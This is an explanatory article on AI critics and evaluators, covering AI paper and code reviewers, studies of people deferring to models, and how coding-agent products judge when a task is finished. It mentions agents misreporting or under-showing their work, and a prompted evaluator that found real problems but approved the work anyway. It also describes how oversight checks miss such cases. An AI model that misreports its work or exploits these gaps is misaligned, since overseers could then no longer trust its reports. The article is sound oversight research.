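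Adding more AI reviewers may not restore the variety of issues that human reviewers raise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the issues they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Human reviewers did not raise about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, so one AI reviewer could still add something to a human panel.

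### Code reviewers in everyday use

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT's approach with a reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that this access led to more serious bugs found and fewer false alarms than showing the model only the changed lines. They also deliberately made the reviewer report fewer problems, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

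P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a critic's comment about it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worthwhile if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. A comment that could save only 5 minutes would not be worth making even if it were certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate critic for training a generator, one that reports as many errors as possible, because false alarms do much less harm in that setting.

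Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings from the company's own reviewer as incorrect, and that the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but not how often the comments are right. A developer may make a change because a comment sounds plausible, or ignore a false comment without marking it. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments struggled to tell whether they were correct when the code wasn't their own. Trębacz had also dismissed comments that an hour's investigation showed to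 be right.

Some developers have begun to treat a review with no complaints as a sign that code is safe to deploy. The reviewer is also the same model as the generator, so both may miss the same errors. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes. This is better evidence than positive reactions because it depends on what happened to the code. But OpenAI gives no figures, and other changes in how its engineers work could have contributed to the drop.

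*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had advice from a language model. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The study shows that such help can improve decisions in practice, although the model advised on people's work instead of another model's.

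### Deferring to the model

A person and a model together can outscore either one alone even if the person never checks what the model says. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 70. If the model is right on 70% of those, the person gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. If the model would also have been right on 70% of the first 30, it would have scored 70 alone.

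This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is independently right on a share m of all questions, the team's advantage over the model is k(1 − m). This advantage is 9 points in the example but would fall to 1.5 points if the model were right 95% of the time. If the person knows none of the answers, k is zero and the team has no advantage.

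Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that this strategy partly explains the result of an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people talking with a language model answered questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues analysed the conversations about MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who ended with a right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended with a wrong answer had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Longer conversations might have led to better answers if questioning the model had exposed its errors.

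The pattern does not prove that people were deferring, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. It did not appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They could rarely have known those answers already, so something other than this strategy must have helped them.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked with it were right 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score.

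People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

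The list did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on that.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, though their confidence rose less when the answers were wrong. Many participants treated the absence of contradictory evidence as support for GPT-4. One participant who could not settle a legal question accepted GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions it listed were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

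Recchia and colleagues say that their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They tested simple methods, not debates with several rounds, on questions with two possible answers, and the participants were not experts. They also note that people might be less biased when the work is easier to evaluate. For the method they tested, however, the figures make a benefit of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely.

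### Telling assistance from persuasion

Researchers cannot tell whether a critic helps people evaluate work or merely persuades them unless they know what people do when the critic is wrong. People who have learned to evaluate the work should accept most of the critic's correct verdicts and overrule many of its wrong ones, while people who are merely persuaded will accept both at similar rates. A study that reports only how often people agree with the critic cannot distinguish these cases.

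The break-even condition for revision also applies here, with the critic's verdict as the first answer and the person as the reviser. Having the person revise the critic's verdicts is more accurate than always accepting them only if the share of verdicts that are right is below the break-even point, c / (c + d).

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for such a test. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI system check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individuals working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance for people rating the sentences the AI was less certain about. The table shows results on those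 280 sentences for three of the conditions.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from web pages | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts persuaded people whether the AI was right or wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, presumably because people could read the evidence without knowing what the AI had concluded. Showing arguments for both verdicts did not worsen people's judgments when the AI was wrong, but it also did not help when the AI was right.

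With quotations, people's final ratings were right for 64.0% of the sentences the AI got wrong (c) and wrong for 20.7% of those it got right (d). These rates put the break-even point at an AI accuracy of about 76%. The AI was 60.5% accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences, so people improved on its verdicts. Over the whole set, it was 87.7% accurate, and people with the same c and d would have made the results worse.

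Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 89.3% when people had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw quotations. The method depends on the AI's confidence scores being reasonably well calibrated, because people never check the AI's confident errors.

Giving people evidence they can check quickly also seems to have helped in a legal task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. Many requirements concern facts such as an address or the date of a last payment, which are much easier to confirm than an argument about surgery.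 But few cases had defects, so the study provides less evidence about whether people would notice a defect that the assistant missed.

Planting errors in a critic's output tests this more directly. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Education experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in its output and with 10% of its correct judgments. As critics of the AI judge, the experts had a J of 0.34. They noticed 51% of the judge's false positives and 40% of its false negatives. Noticing an error had little effect on the experts' own ratings. They revised these about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct judgment (17%).

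Few studies test people on work that they clearly cannot do alone. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave graduates difficult school mathematics questions. The graduates scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two answers by Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3% when they also read two of the model's critiques of those answers. The model's answers were right 63.3% of the time, so the graduates did better than if they had accepted one of them.

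The experiment is based on the idea that a critique of a critique may be easier to judge than the original work. A meta-verifier applies a similar idea in training. But with critiques, people scored only 1.6 points higher than with the answers alone, a difference of about one question if the test had 64 questions, as the scores suggest. When people also read critiques of the critiques, the score fell to 65.6%. Most of the overall gain came from seeing two answers, perhaps because a disagreement between them showed where at least one was wrong.

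The value of assistance can also change as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than no assistance. A developer who tests a critic with beginners may therefore need to test it again once the beginners have had some practice.

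## In working products, who decides that an agent is finished?

Several companies now offer coding agents that can work for hours without supervision, so a model usually has to decide when the work is done. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent judges its own work. Anthropic's products prompt a second model to decide, while OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a critic trained to predict success.

### Codex: the agent judges itself

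OpenAI added the /goal command to Codex in April 2026 and made it generally available on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). The user writes an objective that Codex can check, such as making a home page usable in less than a second. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, this text is Codex's first instruction, and Codex also uses it to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex stops when it is confident it has met the objective, and that they don't need to monitor it.

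The /goal feature in Codex CLI seems to work mainly through prompts that the program inserts at the end of a turn (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, describes the audit these prompts require. Before marking a goal complete, Codex must turn the objective into a checklist, match each requirement to evidence, and inspect the files and test output. Passing the tests isn't enough if the goal requires more than the tests cover.

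Codex can therefore test its claims, but a model that misread the goal while working may misread it again during the audit. Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, has had a similar command since June. xAI's *Introducing /goal* (2026) says the agent will continue until the task is "completed and verified", but doesn't specify which model verifies it.

A well-written goal can leave the agent less to judge. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends writing goals as specific success criteria instead of instructions. In one case, the security firm had an agent turn known vulnerabilities into rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one, so a rule that flagged everything or nothing would fail.

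### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

Claude Code's /goal command gives the decision to a different model. After each turn, as Anthropic explains, the program sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met:** Claude takes another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
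- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate. For example, if the condition is that certain tests pass, Claude runs them and the evaluator reads the result. The user might add that no other test file may change, which the evaluator can check only if Claude also shows which files it changed.

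This arrangement should be good at catching an agent that skipped a step or stopped too soon. It offers less protection when Claude misreports something it never displayed.

Checking after every turn also creates many chances to stop too early. Suppose the evaluator has a 2% chance per turn of marking an unfinished task complete, and its errors are independent. Of the tasks that need more than 20 turns, it would stop about a third by turn 20. Users who want a firmer check can write a "Stop hook", which can run a script at the same point in the loop.

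The judge in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, receives even less. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, it receives the goal, roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's latest reply, and information about any processes still running. In one example, where the goal is to create four small text files, the judge accepts the work without opening any of them because the agent reports having created them. In Mohammadi's customer support experiment, a judge that received only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

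Hermes lets users make up for this with "quality gates", which are commands that must succeed before the judge gives a verdict. If a test suite fails, for example, Hermes sends the output back to the agent without consulting the judge. The judge still has to approve work that passes, so a gate can prevent a false acceptance but never cause one. A faulty test can block correct work, so Hermes pauses the goal after a gate has used up its retries, three by default.

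### Graders that can inspect the work

Anthropic also runs Managed Agents, a service for developers who build their own agents. Its "outcomes" feature, described in *Define outcomes*, requires a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. A grader checks each criterion and either accepts the work or explains what is missing. This loop allows three rounds by default and 20 at most. It also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the task.

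The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) adds that each round starts a fresh grader with the same model and tools as the agent. A fresh grader should avoid the inflated scores that Pan and colleagues found when a judge had seen earlier rounds, but it may still share the agent's misconceptions because it is the same model.

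Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the feature on a short report about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader opened every cited web page, searched for the quoted words and checked whether they supported the claim. One criterion required a charging company's profit or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the official filing. The first draft cited a news article, and the second cited a press release filed with the regulator. The grader rejected both and accepted the third version, after about 13 minutes in total.

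Nowicki and Bhat present the third version's result as a complete pass, but it probably should have failed too. It gave EVgo's loss for 2024, although the run was in May 2026, when the annual report for 2025 should already have been available. The grader applied the rule about the type of document but apparently not the requirement that it be the "most recent".

They warn that graders approve everything by default. If a rubric asks only whether the report covers a topic, the grader can approve the report after finding one paragraph on it. Asking for a particular figure or document forces the grader to look for evidence. They also advise making the grader strict, because a grader that is too strict adds an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with a bad version.

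That advice understates the harm of strict grading, since an unnecessary revision can damage correct work. Long rubrics also make false rejections more likely. The charging report had 25 checks, one for each of seven required topics and three for each of six sources. If the grader wrongly failed each satisfied check 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would send back about 40% of flawless reports.

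Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Success rose by 8.4% in producing Word files and by 10.1% in producing PowerPoint files. Anthropic does not give the starting success rates, the number of tasks or how much computing each method used.

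Some of the gain may come from telling the agent more about what the user wants. In the charging example, the agent saw the list of topics but not the rubric, so it didn't learn that it needed an official filing until the grader rejected its draft. A fairer comparison would give the agent the rubric in both conditions and add the grader in only one.

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a similar loop called RubricMiddleware, described in its *Grading rubrics*. The developer chooses the grader, which is often a smaller or cheaper model than the agent. The grader reads only the transcript unless the developer gives it tools, such as one that runs tests.

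LangChain's example shows that testing can also introduce errors. The user asks for a function that returns the repeated elements of a list "in the order they first appear". For the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 1], the natural answer is [1, 2], because 1 appears before 2. But the test suite requires [2, 1], the order in which the repetitions occur. A grader that relied on this suite would reject a function that did what the user asked, and accept it only after a revision made it wrong.

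### Making a prompted grader stricter

In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described how much work it took to get useful verdicts from a general model. The model, acting as an evaluator, used a browser to click through applications that another copy of Claude had built. In early runs, it found real problems, then concluded that they were minor and approved the work anyway. Its testing was also superficial and missed subtler bugs.

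The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the evaluator seemed to grade reasonably, though it still missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

In one comparison, a single agent and a system with an evaluator each built a game-making program from a prompt. In the single agent's program, the game didn't respond to the controls. The other system's program worked, but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. That system also had a planner that greatly expanded the specification, so the evaluator doesn't account for all of the difference in cost or quality.

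The evaluator became less useful when a better generator, Claude Opus 4.6, replaced Opus 4.5. It still helped on the hardest parts, but added needless expense on tasks the new model already did reliably. As the break-even condition predicts, a reviewer has fewer errors to fix when more of the work is correct from the start.

### OpenHands: a critic trained on real use

The evaluators described so far are general models following instructions. OpenHands instead trained a critic specifically to predict whether an agent's work will succeed. Wang and colleagues, whose SWE-bench tests are described earlier, built it from 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent said it was finished.

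The main measure of success was "code survival", the share of the lines an agent added or changed that remained in the final merged code. If an agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remained, survival was 0.75. The best version of the critic counted only full survival as success. Code survival reflects what users did with the code, but it can be wrong, because a user might rewrite correct code for style or merge code with an undiscovered bug.

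Only 4% of the segments had a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label the segments for 24 features, such as whether the agent had skipped tests or misunderstood the request. They then trained the critic to predict both the features and survival. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

Learning the features helped the critic work with different agents. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, a critic trained only on survival did 8.1 percentage points worse than random choice, while one that also learned the features did 2.6 points better.

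On real segments not seen in training, the critic trained on real use had an AUROC of 0.69, while one trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Even 0.69 is weak for deciding when to stop. In the published results, the critic accepted 87% of successful segments, but only 60% of the segments it accepted were successful. About 54% of all test segments were apparently successful, judging by the results of other critics that accepted nearly everything. The critic must therefore have accepted about two-thirds of the unsuccessful segments, which gives a J of about 0.19.

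It did better at stopping on SWE-bench, where the loop ended with a correct solution to about 76% of the issues tested. Every issue had at least one success among its eight recorded attempts. The loop averaged only 1.35 attempts per issue, so it could have used all eight on at most 5% of issues. The critic must therefore have accepted a failed attempt on at least 19% of issues.

Even this result needs confirmation. The same stopping rule gained 12.9 points over random choice when it used the critic trained only on benchmark runs, although that critic's highest-scoring picks were 12.3 points worse than random. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless the stopping test favours critics for some reason other than accurate scoring.

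OpenHands calls the critic in its product highly experimental. The critic scores the agent's work by default for users of OpenHands' own model service, who can switch it off. It can send work back only if the user turns on "iterative refinement". The agent then gets another round if the critic puts the chance of success below 60% or the chance of any particular problem above 75%. The default limit is three rounds.

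The second condition can send back work that the critic expects to succeed. OpenHands gives the example of a task with a 70% chance of success and an 82% chance of insufficient testing. On SWE-bench, the success rate was 21 percentage points lower when o3 had flagged insufficient testing, but in real use the difference was 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. Testing too little may still be bad practice, but it poorly predicts whether users will keep the code.

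### What happens when the evaluator is wrong

The products differ in what the evaluator can see and whether it can check a claim for itself.

| Product | Who decides | What the evaluator sees | Can it test a claim? | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex /goal | The agent | Its own work and files | Yes | Token budget, if set |
| Claude Code /goal | Small general model | Condition and conversation | No | None, unless the user writes one into the condition |
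| Hermes /goal | General model | Goal and end of the latest reply | No, but gates can run first | 20 turns |
| Managed Agents outcomes | Same model as the agent, in a new context | Rubric and finished work | Yes | 3 rounds |
| RubricMiddleware | Model chosen by the developer | Rubric and transcript | Only if given tools | 3 rounds |
| OpenHands critic | Trained critic | Record of the agent's actions | No | 3 rounds |

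An evaluator meant to read the whole record may still miss something important if the record is too long. Wang and colleagues' critic could read 64,000 tokens, and longer records lost their beginning, where the user's request normally appears. At least a tenth of the real segments exceeded that limit.

In all six products, a false acceptance ends the work and leaves the user to discover the error. A false rejection leads to another round, in which the agent may damage correct work. None of the documented loops compares a revision with the previous version before keeping it, although Anthropic's engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

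Limits reduce the work wasted on repeated false rejections, but they also let a loop end without an acceptance. When LangChain's system reaches its limit, the record of the last evaluation still reads "needs revision", and the run's final status is stored elsewhere. A developer who checks only whether the agent has stopped could mistake rejected work for accepted work.

Claude Code has no fixed limit on turns. It stops if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, but an agent that keeps making unnecessary changes would not trigger this safeguard. Users can add a limit such as 20 turns to the condition, though the evaluator has to judge from the conversation whether Claude has reached it.

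Another kind of error is a mistaken verdict of "impossible", which makes the agent abandon work it could have completed. After this verdict, Claude Code clears the goal, so the user has to set it again. Hermes only pauses the goal, which makes the mistake easier to undo.

The products also respond differently when the evaluator fails. If the judge in Hermes returns an error, the agent continues, and the limit of 20 turns prevents an endless loop. In LangChain's system, an error in the grader ends the run, leaving the latest version without a verdict.

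None of the makers publishes false acceptance and false rejection rates for the decision to stop. Nous Research describes both errors and says it designed its judge to make false acceptances rarer than false rejections, but gives no figures. Anthropic reports how much its outcomes feature improved results, which doesn't show how often the grader accepts bad work. For example, if the feature raised the success rate from 60% to 70% and the grader eventually accepted everything, 30% of the accepted work would still be wrong.

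OpenHands comes closest to publishing error rates for a critic that decides when to stop, but its precision and recall figures don't seem to describe the threshold used for stopping. Wang and colleagues report that on SWE-bench, the critic trained only on benchmark runs accepted 99% of successful attempts. Yet with a stopping threshold of 0.5, it took an average of 5.12 attempts to stop. More than half of all attempts on those issues succeeded, so a critic that accepted nearly every success would have stopped much sooner. The product's thresholds of 60% and 75% have no published error rates either.

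Developers can measure these rates for their own tasks. LangChain's system can pass every verdict to a logging function, and Claude Code shows each verdict and its reason in the transcript. A developer would need to check a sample of both accepted and rejected work, because user complaints would mostly reveal false acceptances.
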